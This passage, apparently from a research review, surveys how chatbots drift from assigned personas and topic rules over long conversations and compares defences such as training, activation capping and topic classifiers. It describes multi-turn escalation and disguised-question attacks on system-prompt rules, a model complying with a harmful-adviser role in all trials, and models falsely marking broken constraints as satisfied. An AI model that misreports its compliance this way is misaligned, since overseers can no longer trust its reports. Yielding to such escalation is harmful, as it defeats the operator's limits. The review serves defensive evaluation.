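An eight-round exchange between two chatbots is a poor model of a long conversation with a customer. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tested seven models over more than 100 rounds with human-style user messages. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Nemotron. They played eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat.

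The researchers ran two kinds of dialogue. In one, the user interviewed the character about its life and opinions. In the other, the user asked for ordinary help, such as a four-day itinerary for Lyon or a recipe for shortbread. They cut each finished dialogue at ten points, from no history to the full conversation, and asked the same test questions after each cut. This let them measure many effects of length without writing a new dialogue for every question.

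Another language model rated each reply for its knowledge of the character's background, its style, and whether it stayed in character. All three ratings fell over time, and fell further in the dialogues about ordinary tasks. The replies became more like those of the same model with no role, rather than erratic, and the number of word patterns that distinguished the two fell by 41% between the first round and the last. Larger models lost less of the role, but even the largest lost some. No dialogue came near the model's context limit, so the software hadn't cut off the role description.

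These results support the first half of the hypothesis, that a model gradually returns to its default. They are also discouraging for a bank, whose customers ask the chatbot for help with tasks rather than asking it about itself. However, a bank helper is much closer to a general assistant than a vampire is. The change from bank helper to general assistant might therefore be quicker, or it might hardly matter.

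The results gave less support to the second half of the hypothesis, that limits loosen as the role fades. Luz de Araujo and colleagues asked the models harmful questions and harmless ones that sounded harmful, such as how to "kill" a Python script. At the start, models with a role answered more of the harmful questions than models without one. As the conversation went on and the role faded, the models with a role refused more of the harmful questions. In the interview dialogues, they also refused more of the harmless ones. Gemma 3 27B, playing a witch, helped with staging a massacre for a television show at the start but refused after 102 rounds.

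Refusals of violent requests rose as the model lost its role, so losing a role doesn't loosen every limit. The result fits a narrower account, in which the model returns to the default assistant's limits. The default assistant refuses to help with violence, which would explain the rise. It readily provides recipes, so a bank's chatbot that returned to the default would refuse fewer requests for them. The experiment didn't include a topic rule, so it can't confirm the prediction about recipes.

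The results for instruction-following were also mixed. Models with a role at first followed general instructions less well than models without one. In the interviews, they caught up as the role faded. In the task dialogues, both groups improved and then got worse. Accuracy on a test of exact constraints, such as using four different conjunctions, fell steadily in the task dialogues. A model can therefore return to its default behavior and still become less reliable at following precise instructions.

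### Sarcastic and cold chatbots

In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) used two roles closer to those of a commercial chatbot, a sarcastic adviser and a cold, machine-like one. Both were supposed to give sound advice. A language model wrote the user's side of 100 conversations about finance, medicine, mental health and entertainment, each 100 turns long. The researchers replayed these messages to three models in each role and with no role, which produced 90,000 replies.

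An automatic judge scored every reply on seven-point scales. For the sarcastic role, the researchers averaged the scores for harm, negative emotion and inappropriate communication, and for the cold role they averaged empathy and human-likeness. They then calculated how far each reply was from the same model's reply with no role:

| Model and role | Distance from default, early turns | Distance from default, late turns |
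|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, sarcastic | 2.78 | 1.16 |
| GPT-4o mini, sarcastic | 2.84 | 1.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, sarcastic | 3.80 | 3.65 |
| DeepSeek-V3, cold | 2.71 | 1.96 |
| GPT-4o mini, cold | 2.61 | 2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, cold | 2.97 | 2.51 |

DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini lost more than half of their sarcasm, while Gemini kept nearly all of it. All three became warmer in the cold role but kept most of their coldness. The models returned toward their defaults about twice as strongly in finance, medicine and mental health, taken together, as in entertainment.

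The method has some weaknesses. The software kept only a sliding window of the conversation, so later turns didn't always mean a longer context. The researchers also guided the judge with human-rated examples from the same role and part of the conversation, which could have pulled its scores for late replies towards those of the late examples. The examples can't fully explain the drift, though, because Gemini's sarcasm barely changed under the same procedure.

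Gemini's consistency could also be a weakness, because a model that stays firmly in its assigned role might stay just as firmly in a role that a user has persuaded it to adopt. In a separate test, Reani and colleagues told the models to play a deliberately unethical and psychologically harmful adviser. Gemini complied in all 100 trials, whereas GPT-4o mini refused or overrode the instruction in all 100 and the DeepSeek service blocked every request.

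Some evidence also suggests that models drift towards their own habits when nobody assigns them a style. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate controversial subjects for 20 turns. Each model that debated a copy of itself ended up in its own recognisable style, whatever the subject. When different models debated, they shifted each other's style, and Claude Haiku had much more influence than GPT-4.1 nano.

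### The Assistant Axis

A model's default persona can also drift. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this by looking inside three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. A model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, called *activations*. The researchers looked for a pattern in these numbers that shows how closely the model is acting as its usual assistant self.

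They found it as follows:

1. They listed 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each.
2. They asked the model the same 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role.
3. A second model discarded answers that didn't express the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the remaining ones.
4. They did the same for the model's ordinary answers, with no role.
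5. They subtracted the average across the roles from the ordinary average.

The result is a direction in activation space called the *Assistant Axis*. A reply's position along it shows how assistant-like the model's internal state is. Roles such as consultant, reviewer and tutor are near the assistant end, and roles such as ghost and bard are near the other. An independent statistical search for the main way the roles differed produced nearly the same direction.

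Lu and colleagues then had other models play users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains. The target models moved only slightly from the assistant end in coding and writing, but much further in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. In some case studies of these last two kinds, the models ended up giving replies dangerous to a distressed user.

The latest message affected drift more than the length of the conversation did. Its meaning explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, though that message depended on the conversation so far. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and practical help kept the model near its default, while emotional confidences and demands that it describe its inner experience moved it away. After a user had persuaded Qwen to play a broker of insider information, a series of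 ordinary how-to questions brought it back towards the default, and it then refused a harmful request in half of the repeated runs.

This suggests that routine questions about cards would keep a bank's chatbot near the assistant end, but that a conversation about a bereavement or a divorce might not. However, the target models in these conversations had no system prompt, and so no assigned role or topic rule. The experiment therefore measured only movement away from the default persona.

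#### Holding a model in place

The researchers also developed a way to prevent the movement, called *activation capping*. Let h be the activations at one layer of the model, v the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and τ the lowest position the operator will accept. The software makes the replacement

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0).

If τ is 5 and the model's position h·v is 3, the minimum is −2, so the software adds 2v and the position becomes 5. If the position is already 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of positions in their recorded answers and applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. The cap cut harmful replies to prompts that assign a dangerous role by nearly 60%, without lowering the overall score on four tests of ability.

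However, capping may hold the model in the wrong place for a topic allowlist. "Generalist", about the broadest role possible, was highly similar to the default assistant in all three models. Capping keeps a model from turning into a mystic or a devoted companion, but a general assistant can write lasagne recipes while staying within the cap. A bank would need an axis that separated "bank helper" from "general assistant", and it isn't clear that the two differ enough internally for anyone to find one. A bank that rents its model couldn't apply the cap in any case.

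### Very long coding sessions

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, looked for drift in real work instead of invented conversations. Their main test used a programming session with 1,242 user turns, in which the coding assistant took 9,643 steps. They copied the context at 12 points, asked each of 23 models an unrelated question such as "What's your favorite programming language?", and discarded the copy. As a control, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length.

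At the start of a conversation, a model typically replies that it has no preferences. After the coding session, one model chose Python and praised its instant feedback. A judge scored such replies from 0 to 3 for how closely they matched the usual assistant manner. Of the 23 models, 17 scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after the filler. In a later extension, Claude Opus 5's score dropped by 1.2 points and GPT-6's by almost nothing.

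The change appeared early and didn't keep growing. It persisted through compaction, the automatic summarising that shortens a long context. Across 169 compactions in 57 sessions, the average gap between real session and filler changed by only 0.03 points. Summarising a conversation therefore may not return a bank's chatbot to its original manner.

The size of the effect is much less certain. In the larger set of 57 sessions, the main judge's scores dropped by an average of 0.165 points, but even the direction of the change varied among five judges from different model families. Unrelated or shuffled coding sessions had a similar effect, so the cause seems to be coding work in general rather than the history of a particular session. For most of the 23 models, the transcript came from a Claude model, which may have influenced their style.

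Ding and colleagues restored the model's usual manner by inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the exchange included an explicit statement that the model had no aesthetic preferences, and the researchers then tested the model by asking about its preferences.

### Five meanings of "drift"

These studies measured different things, and their results can't go on a single scale:

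| Study | Starting point | What counted as drift | Longest conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | An instruction in the system prompt | Lower obedience, scored by a program | 8 rounds in the main test |
| Luz de Araujo and colleagues | A fictional character | Weaker knowledge, style and consistency | Over 100 rounds |
| Lu and colleagues | The default assistant | Movement of the activations | 15 turns |
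| Reani and colleagues | A sarcastic or cold adviser | A tone closer to the default | 100 turns |
| Ding and colleagues | The default assistant | Less assistant-like answers about itself | 2,484 user turns |

The fictional characters and the sarcastic advisers moved towards the default assistant persona, while the models that began with that persona moved away from it. These findings are compatible if the content of a conversation matters as well as its length. Requests for practical help move a model towards its general assistant persona, while intimate or philosophical talk moves it away. A bank's chatbot could therefore become a general assistant with one customer and a confidant with another.

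Asking a chatbot about its role or its rules is a poor test of whether it still follows them. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026), a trial of reminders, cites earlier findings that models still answer direct questions in keeping with their role after their behaviour in open conversation has changed.

### Does losing the role loosen the rule?

The best reason to think that topic limits can depend on a model's persona comes from single-question tests by Lei and colleagues. Five models given an opening description that amounted to little more than a role refused, on average, about half of the plain off-topic questions. If an operator supplies only that description, any refusal of a harmless request depends on the model staying in the role. The full prompt raised refusals well above half, so an operator who writes out the topic rule has some protection that needn't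 depend on the role.

Ding and colleagues provide some evidence that a model's manner can change while it still follows instructions. They told 12 of the models to output a single command with no introduction or formatting. After the coding session, the four Claude models often broke this rule, but most of the others still followed it, including models whose manner had changed. However, the instruction came at the end of the context, and models might be less likely to follow a topic rule written 50 turns earlier.

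Even if a chatbot lost its role and its topic limit at the same turn, losing the role needn't have caused it to lose the limit. Both are usually set in the same system prompt, so anything that weakens the prompt's influence could weaken both. A single user message could also affect both. For example, a customer who describes a divorce and asks for advice changes the tone and the subject of the conversation.

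An experiment could separate these explanations by restoring only the role. The tester would make two copies of a long conversation in which the bank's chatbot had begun to answer off-topic questions, and add to one the message "Remember that you are the bank's help assistant", with no mention of topics. The tester would then ask both copies the same off-topic questions and repeat this over many conversations. If the reminder restored both the chatbot's manner as a bank assistant and its refusals, the role was probably helping it follow the topic rule. If the reminder restored only the manner, the bank would have to strengthen the topic rule itself.

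## What happens when users push

In most of the experiments on length and persona, the user had no interest in getting the chatbot to break a rule. Some real customers, however, do ask for off-topic answers. One bank customer may wander from savings rates to pension funds without noticing. Another may ask about pensions, get a refusal and ask again. A few know where the limit is and plan a series of small steps past it. These behaviours strain a restriction to very different degrees, so a test of one is a poor guide to the others.

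### Wandering and planned escalation

Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues (2025) compared innocent wandering with deliberate escalation in *Pluralistic Behavior Suite*. They had GPT-4.1 write 300 policies for assistants in 30 industries, each with permitted and prohibited behaviour, and put each policy in a system prompt. The rules cover behaviour in general, not only topics. For example, a learning platform might forbid its assistant to edit students' essays. As with topic rules, almost none of the prohibited requests would trigger an ordinary safety filter.

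The researchers tested 1,100 prohibitions in three ways. In the simplest test, the user made one clearly prohibited request. In the wandering test, the user asked two to four permitted questions and then a prohibited one related to the last of them. In the escalation test, one language model planned a strategy and another played the user, adapting each message to the chatbot's replies. They had five strategies for each rule and up to seven turns for each strategy. These are the percentages of breaches:

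| Model | Single request | After permitted questions | Escalation, any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 1.8 | 1.7 | 84.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.9 | 7.9 | 76.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.0 | 0.3 | 74.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.8 | 1.7 | 38.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.3 | 0.3 | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.2 | 0.1 | 25.1 |

Wandering made almost no difference, except in Llama 3.1 8B, where it doubled the breaches. This is reassuring for a bank whose customers stray by accident, but the conversations were short and the last question broke a written rule. Real customers are more likely to ask questions along the way that the bank's list neither clearly allows nor forbids, such as whether the savings account beats inflation.

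The escalation figures look far worse, partly because the researchers counted them differently. The first two columns give the share of replies that broke a rule, while the last gives the share of rules broken in at least one of five attempts. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, GPT-4o's 25.1% would mean that about 5.6% of attempts succeeded, and Qwen3 8B's 84.4% would mean about 31%. Some rules were surely easier to break than others, which would put the true average per attempt somewhere between these figures and the ones in the table. Even 5.6% is nearly 30 times GPT-4o's rate for a single request.

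The automatic judge may also have inflated the rates, because some of the breaches it counted did not really break the rule. Two people checked 26 of GPT-4o's replies and agreed only moderately with the judge (a kappa of 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). They agreed more with each other (0.73).

Most of the successful escalations took four turns or fewer, so a limit on conversation length would have to be very strict to prevent them. Similarly, *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) cites findings that attacks spread over several turns get past defences that resist single-turn attacks.

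The models in the table are no longer current. Anthropic's system card for the newer Claude Opus 5 reports that it behaved similarly to Opus 4.8 over several turns. It also reports that safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's own chat service improved how the model handled harmful requests in both single-turn and multi-turn tests. This suggests that a system prompt can still help after the first turn, at least with requests the model has already learned to refuse.

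### Asking again

A persistent user repeats the request instead of disguising it or approaching it in steps. If the model imitates its earlier refusals, repeating the request might even make it more likely to refuse again.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) offers some support for this in a two-turn experiment on regulatory compliance. Models that first gave a compliant answer kept to it 80% to 100% of the time when the user neutrally asked them to double-check. Compliant answers given despite pressure in the first turn held up better in the second than those given without pressure. Models that had broken the rule often corrected themselves when asked the same neutral question. GLM, by contrast, tended to abandon its compliant answers and stick to its violations.

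*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection for suicide thoughts?* (2026) examined longer conversations in a very different setting, in which a user declined advice to seek outside help ten times. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept giving the advice through an average of 9.94 of the ten refusals, and GPT-5.6 Luna through 8.17. The share of replies during these refusals that urged outside help ranged from 2.6% to 99.9% across all the chatbots.

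Recommending outside help is the models' own safety habit rather than an operator's rule, and a chatbot that stops repeating the advice hasn't necessarily failed. The four Claude models rarely recommended outside help but asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply. The relevant result for topic restrictions is that models responded differently to the same persistence. Some kept the same position ten times, while others soon changed their approach. A bank therefore can't assume that its model will treat the tenth request for a pension tip like the first, and has to test this.

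### A chatbot that may discuss only wizards

In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) analysed 279,675 messages from a public game in which 15,448 players tried to get a secret password out of a chatbot. They randomly assigned each player a general assistant, a text summariser or a chatbot with a form of topic allowlist, instructions to discuss only wizards. The defences became stronger from level to level.

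However, a player won by obtaining the password, whether or not the chatbot stayed on its subject. The game therefore shows whether a narrow subject helps to protect a secret, but it does not measure how often chatbots left their subject.

Even on that question the results are mixed. Players solved fewer levels against the wizard chatbot than against the general assistant, averaging 1.12 versus 1.50 with GPT-4o mini and 1.37 versus 1.73 with GPT-4. Pfister and colleagues consider this encouraging evidence for narrow applications. But of the players who reached the hardest level, 6.4% beat the wizard chatbot and only 2.9% beat the general assistant. This may be because the earlier wizard levels eliminated more of the weaker players. The defences also differed between versions. One wizard level, for example, used a very crude allowlist that blocked any message without the word "wizard".

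### After the first breach

An operator also needs to know whether a chatbot recovers after a breach or becomes easier to lead off topic. In the OffTopicEval test in which a human-resources assistant first answered a disguised off-topic question, Llama then refused only about half of the plain ones. The full results cover five models and include disguised follow-up questions. These are the refusal rates, in percent, after the breach and in fresh conversations:

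| Model | Plain, fresh | Plain, after a breach | Disguised, fresh | Disguised, after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6 | 53.0 | 68.9 | 2.8 |
| Phi-4 15B | 87.6 | 58.7 | 66.7 | 8.3 |
| Qwen-3 30B | 99.9 | 80.6 | 94.9 | 69.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 97.7 | 99.1 | 74.2 | 23.3 |
| Mistral 24B | 99.9 | 99.3 | 92.9 | 29.2 |

All five models refused far fewer disguised questions after a breach. Gemma and Mistral still refused almost every undisguised question, so the restriction still had some effect on them. They may have followed the example of the first exchange only when a new request resembled it.

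Lei and colleagues conclude that a single breach severely weakens later refusals. Their table fits that description, but the test has no control conversation that opens with a proper question about pay or leave, so some of the decline could come from having any earlier exchange. The assistant they tested was also unusual. It was built on Llama and refused 68.9% of disguised questions in fresh conversations, compared with an average of 4.2% across all 21 assistants. Most of the other assistants built on Llama refused almost no disguised questions to begin with, so a breach could hardly lower their refusal rates.

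#### Scripted replies against an instruction

One possible cause is that the model imitates its own earlier breach. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) measured how well models follow an instruction when earlier replies in the conversation break it. The user's first message gave an instruction for the whole conversation, such as to translate every question into Russian. The researchers then added 1 to 50 exchanges in which scripted replies, presented as the model's own, did something else, such as translate into French. They then asked a new question and checked whether the model followed the instruction or the pattern.

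Across 13 models and all conversation lengths tested, the models followed the instruction 43% of the time on tasks such as translation and 27% of the time when it was to repeat a fixed phrase. On the translation-like tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell to 50% or below after two scripted replies, Claude Opus 4.6 after 22 and GPT-5.2 after 43. When GPT-5.2 reasoned before replying, its average on these tasks rose from 57% to 92%.

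The content of the rule may matter too. Models were more likely to keep following an instruction to say "I love being helpful" than one to say "I hate being helpful" (32% versus 18%). Refusing a harmless question goes against a model's training to be helpful, so models might stop refusing harmless questions sooner than they stop refusing dangerous requests.

Llama 3.3 70B resisted the scripted replies better than any other model, following the instruction 99% of the time with fixed phrases and 70% with tasks. Yet in OffTopicEval its refusal rates fell further than those of the other four models. The wording of the disguised question, which was still in the context, is a more likely cause of that drop than imitation.

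To tell whether the model was copying its earlier answer or reacting to the wording of the disguised question, a tester could keep the question and replace the answer with a refusal. If the refusal rate on later questions recovered, the model had been copying its answer. If the rate stayed low, the wording was responsible, and deleting only the chatbot's bad reply would not repair the conversation.

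### Does the erosion level off?

In two experiments, chatbots kept to their restrictions less well as users pushed, but the decline stopped early. If each concession made the next one easier without limit, any restriction would eventually collapse under steady pressure.

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) had models rewrite a passage over eight turns. Each version had to have exactly three bullet points, a formal academic tone and 100 to 200 words. From the second turn on, the user made requests that conflicted with these requirements, mildly at first and then more strongly. For example, the user asked for a more conversational tone or a personal anecdote.

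The researchers measured how far each model's behaviour was from that of GPT-4.1, a stronger model that they used as a reference. At each turn, they compared the probabilities that the two models gave to possible next tokens. If q(y) is the tested model's probability for a token y and p(y) is the reference model's, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* is

D = Σ q(y) × ln(q(y) / p(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. If the reference gives the refusal a probability of 0.9 and the tested model gives it 0.5, then D is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51.

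To find where the divergence settles, the researchers fitted a straight line to its change from one turn to the next:

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ + noise.

The *equilibrium* is the level of divergence at which the expected change is zero, or −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so the equilibrium was about 20.4. For Llama 3.1 70B, it was 14.8. The divergence fluctuated around these levels and did not keep growing, even though the user's pushes became stronger. Reminders of the original rules lowered the estimated equilibrium to 17.6 for the smaller model but raised it to 15.7 for the larger one.

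The fit is good evidence that divergence didn't build up over eight turns, but it doesn't show that a model recovers after a lapse. Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative b as a restoring force that pulls a drifting model back. But b would also be about −1 if the divergence at each turn varied randomly around a fixed average, independently of the turn before, because a lower value would usually follow a high one. Llama 3.1 70B's b was −1.05.

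Divergence can also be stable but large. In the researchers' example, Llama 3.1 8B exceeded the word limit at the second and third turns while GPT-4.1 kept to it. Because the measure compares whole probability distributions, an operator can't use it to learn how often a model broke a rule.

#### Restating a rule while breaking it

*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) measured rule-breaking directly. Seven models developed research proposals from 38 briefs, each with five to eight firm constraints, such as limits on resources. Over six turns, the user either wrote only "Continue" or pressed for more novelty, a stronger design and extra components. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model to restate its constraints.

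As in Zhu and Yuan's test, the models could almost always restate the constraints, but their proposals departed from the brief. With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, the share of pressured conversations in which the model restated the constraints correctly but failed to satisfy at least one ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3 70B. With GPT-5.4 as judge, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%.

The Opus judge rated about nine in ten of these failures as stretching a constraint rather than clearly violating it. But human raters found outright violations in 36.6% of the pressured proposals they checked, compared with 7.7% of those written in response to a single request. Pressure also lowered adherence scores by about 0.3 points on a four-point scale compared with extra turns in which the user wrote only "Continue".

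The models violated 2.5% of prohibitions, compared with 19.8% of resource limits, which is mildly encouraging for topic rules. This doesn't fit the idea that prohibitions are the first rules to fail, though repeated requests for extra components put more pressure on resource limits than on prohibitions.

Kruthof had the models end with a checklist of the constraints, but these checks did not catch departures from them. When the list included a constraint that the proposal had departed from, the model marked it as satisfied in 223 of 229 cases and never flagged it as broken.

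The evidence that the decline levels off comes from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of two models that Kruthof scored at every turn. The share of its proposals that failed at least one constraint rose from 42% at turn 1 to 79% at turn 2, and then only to 87% by turn 5. GPT-5.4's failure rate never exceeded 21%, so it had no large decline that could level off.

#### Why a plateau may be too high

Flash-Lite's failure rate became fairly stable, with most proposals breaking or stretching a constraint. Even a much lower stable rate could be unacceptable to a bank. If 1,000 customers each ask ten off-topic questions and the chatbot answers 5% of them, the bank should expect 500 off-topic answers, which may be tolerable if they are recipes but not if they are tax advice.

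An early plateau also makes turn limits less useful. If most of the damage occurs by the second turn, a 20-turn limit will prevent very little of it.

Even when the average breach rate is steady, the restriction may have failed completely in some conversations. A 5% breach rate could mean that every conversation carries the same small risk, or that the chatbot refuses reliably in most conversations and answers almost anything in a few, which would fit the OffTopicEval results after a first breach. The second pattern is worse for a bank worried about people using its chatbot as a free general assistant, because those people would soon find the conversations that work and stay in them. Tests with six or eight turns of pressure also can't show whether a plateau lasts until turn 50.

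## Training, topic classifiers and reminders

If persistent customers can get a bank's chatbot to go off topic, the bank can train the model to refuse, put a topic classifier in front of it, or add reminders as the conversation goes on. Researchers have tried all three, with mixed results. Most trials of topic rules used single questions, while those with longer conversations mostly measured something other than whether the chatbot stayed on topic.

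### Training a model to refuse

At IBM, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, compared five ways of restricting a model to chosen tasks:

- A system prompt told the model to answer only requests related to the permitted tasks and to reply "I cannot answer that" to all others. The researchers kept this prompt in place for the other four methods.
- Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on examples, with correct answers to permitted requests and the stock refusal for forbidden ones.
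- Preference training paired a real answer with the stock refusal for each request, and taught the model to prefer the answer if the request was permitted and the refusal if it wasn't.
- A probe, which is a small separate network, read the model's activations for each request and decided whether to accept it. The model itself didn't change.
- Circuit breakers, a training method from research on dangerous requests, disrupted the model's activations for forbidden requests so that it couldn't write a coherent answer.

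Circuit breakers work as follows. Let h(x) be the model's activations for a request x before training, and h′(x) its activations afterwards. For permitted requests, training minimises

‖h′(x) − h(x)‖²,

which keeps the activations as they were. For forbidden requests, it minimises

max(0, cos(h′(x), h(x))),

which reaches zero once the new activations are at right angles to the old ones.

In one experiment, the researchers permitted six kinds of text task, such as summarising news and judging whether a film review was positive. The refusal examples came from only two kinds of forbidden task, which were maths word problems and working out the result of a described function. The test included those two and two more that the model hadn't seen in training, general question answering and everyday requests such as writing a recipe. These are the percentages of requests that Mistral 7B refused:

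| Method | Permitted tasks | Forbidden tasks seen in training | Forbidden tasks not seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt alone | 10 | 70 | 42 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1 | 95 | 28 |
| Preference training | 1 | 100 | 54 |
| Probe | 19 | 100 | 91 |
| Circuit breakers | 10 | 100 | 79 |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7 | 100 | 54 |

Fine-tuning nearly eliminated wrongful refusals and worked well on the two forbidden tasks in its training data, maths and programming. But the fine-tuned model refused only 28% of the forbidden tasks it had not seen in training, less than with the prompt alone. The prompt was an allowlist with a default refusal, yet the model seems to have learned a denylist, refusing maths and programming and answering everything else.

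The drop from 42% to 28% could be noise, since the results varied a lot between tasks. The test of unseen tasks was also imperfect, because some everyday requests, such as one for a short story, might have been permitted. Neither problem could explain the gap between 95% and 28%.

More varied refusal examples helped. When the researchers instead permitted maths and programming and took refusal examples from the six text tasks, fine-tuning refused 52% of the same two unseen kinds of request, compared with 28% for the prompt alone. The permitted tasks had changed too, so this isn't a clean test of variety. In a separate experiment, Yunis and colleagues varied the number of task types while keeping the number of refusal examples fixed. Fine-tuning did very well with high variety but poorly with low variety, where circuit breakers did better. Most methods needed only 128 examples, so a bank would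 do better to collect refusals of recipes, poems, tax questions and computer code than thousands of refusals of investment questions.

The refusal examples should also include subjects close to the permitted ones. The researchers tried to restrict a model to one kind of summary, such as news summaries, and have it refuse all others. Nearly every trained method managed this when the refusal examples included other kinds of summary. Without them, only the probe and the two methods with circuit breakers did well. If a bank's chatbot isn't supposed to discuss pensions and mortgages, its training data should therefore contain refusals of questions about them.

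The methods that generalised best have practical drawbacks. The probe refused 19% of permitted requests in the first experiment but 4% in the second. Circuit breakers were hard to tune, and small changes in training length had large effects. They also produce nonsense instead of a polite refusal. When a user asked for a letter to their younger self, the model with circuit breakers repeated "words" and "TV", so a bank's software would have to detect and replace such output. Both methods require access to the model's internals, which a bank that rents its model doesn't have.

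None of this shows how the training would hold up in a long conversation. The closest test had only two turns: the model completed a permitted task, then received a forbidden request. This was one of several attacks, and the researchers concluded that no method came close to resisting them all. Fine-tuning was among the weakest methods. The extra turn also made the fine-tuned models worse at the permitted tasks, perhaps because they had been trained only on single requests. NVIDIA trained its older model on whole conversations with distractors inserted, and that model almost never answered an off-topic question, even at the ninth turn. This suggests that a bank should train on conversations rather than isolated questions.

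#### When fine-tuning backfired

Lei and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, and it lowered the overall OffTopicEval scores of both models they trained. They designed ten assistants, with 100 on-topic and 100 off-topic questions for each, and trained Gemma-3 27B and Qwen-3 4B on the resulting 2,000 examples:

| Model | On-topic accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused | Score |
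|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B, before | 73.7% | 94.2% | 18.2% | 63.8 |
| Gemma-3 27B, after | 84.0% | 53.6% | 35.5% | 58.2 |
| Qwen-3 4B, before | 98.5% | 59.6% | 9.1% | 50.9 |
| Qwen-3 4B, after | 99.7% | 2.9% | 6.4% | 8.9 |

Gemma accepted more on-topic questions and refused almost twice as many disguised off-topic ones, but it refused far fewer undisguised off-topic ones. Qwen started answering nearly everything.

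The results most likely differ from the IBM study's because the models had to learn different things. Yunis and colleagues trained a separate model for each set of permitted tasks and tested it on that set. Lei and colleagues wanted one model that could follow the instructions of any narrow assistant, which is harder to learn from ten example assistants. NVIDIA's topic dataset trains the same general skill with 540 sets of topic instructions, and models trained on it improved greatly.

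The training answers may have contributed too. Lei and colleagues generated answers to the on-topic questions by asking each model without a system prompt, so half of the training examples taught the model to write as an unrestricted assistant would. The models may also have learned some superficial difference between the two halves of the training data that didn't carry over to the test's exam questions. The studies used different models, questions and forms of prompt, so comparing them can't settle the cause. A bank that fine-tunes a model should at least measure plain refusals before and after, because training that looks harmless could remove most of them.

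### Separate topic classifiers

A topic classifier doesn't change the main model, so it can't damage the model's existing refusals. An operator can also use one with a rented model.

NVIDIA offers a classifier built on Llama 3.1 8B and trained on its 2024 topic dataset. It reads the operator's topic instructions and the whole conversation, then labels the user's latest message "on-topic" or "off-topic". In the company's example, the instructions forbid talk of travel. The user exchanges greetings with the chatbot, then asks about the most popular beach in Barcelona, and the classifier returns "off-topic". The developers tested it on the dataset's expert-written banking distractors, but their model description includes no accuracy figures.

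*A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, from Singapore's Government Technology Agency, addresses the lack of real user messages to learn from before a chatbot launches. The researchers described what counts as off-topic, including awkward cases such as very short messages. They then had GPT-4o generate more than two million pairs of system prompts and user messages, half on-topic and half off-topic, and used a small part of this data to train two small classifiers. One, a *cross-encoder*, processes the system prompt and message together, while the other, a *bi-encoder*, converts each into numbers separately and then compares them.

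The researchers reported *recall*, the share of off-topic messages that a method caught, and *precision*, the share of the messages it flagged that really were off-topic. Precision depends on how common off-topic messages are, so it is a poor guide to the number of customers a bank would turn away. If a test has equal numbers of on-topic and off-topic messages, with recall r and precision p, the share of on-topic messages wrongly blocked is

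r × (1 − p) / p.

The table applies this to 1,000 messages, 950 of them on-topic, and assumes the test set was evenly split like the full dataset. The last two columns are approximate because the published figures have only two decimal places.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Proper messages blocked, of 950 | Off-topic messages missed, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained cross-encoder | 0.99 | 0.99 | 10 | 0–1 |
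| Trained bi-encoder | 0.99 | 0.95 | 9 | 2–3 |
| GPT-4o mini as an untrained classifier | 0.95 | 0.99 | 50 | 0–1 |
| GPT-4o refusing by itself, on instructions | 0.94 | 0.97 | 59 | 1–2 |
| Similarity between message and system prompt | 0.97 | 0.42 | 12 | 29 |

The trained classifiers caught about as many off-topic messages as GPT-4o did with its own instructions, and wrongly blocked far fewer on-topic ones. A score of how similar each message was to the prompt missed more than half of the off-topic messages. An operator could use this score as a first check that takes little compute, but not as the only check.

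These results probably overstate how well the trained classifiers work. The same model wrote the training and test data, and many of the off-topic messages were easy, such as a request for a Python program sent to a healthcare assistant. The researchers also tested the classifiers on harmful prompts from other datasets, which they treated as off-topic. The cross-encoder, which had done best on the artificial data, caught only 74% to 83% of these prompts, while the bi-encoder caught 86% to 99%. The researchers recommend retraining with real messages after launch.

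The classifiers give each message a probability of being off-topic. The agency, which has used them internally since September 2024, typically sets the blocking threshold between 0.4 and 0.6. Each check takes about 0.03 seconds, which is too short for a customer to notice.

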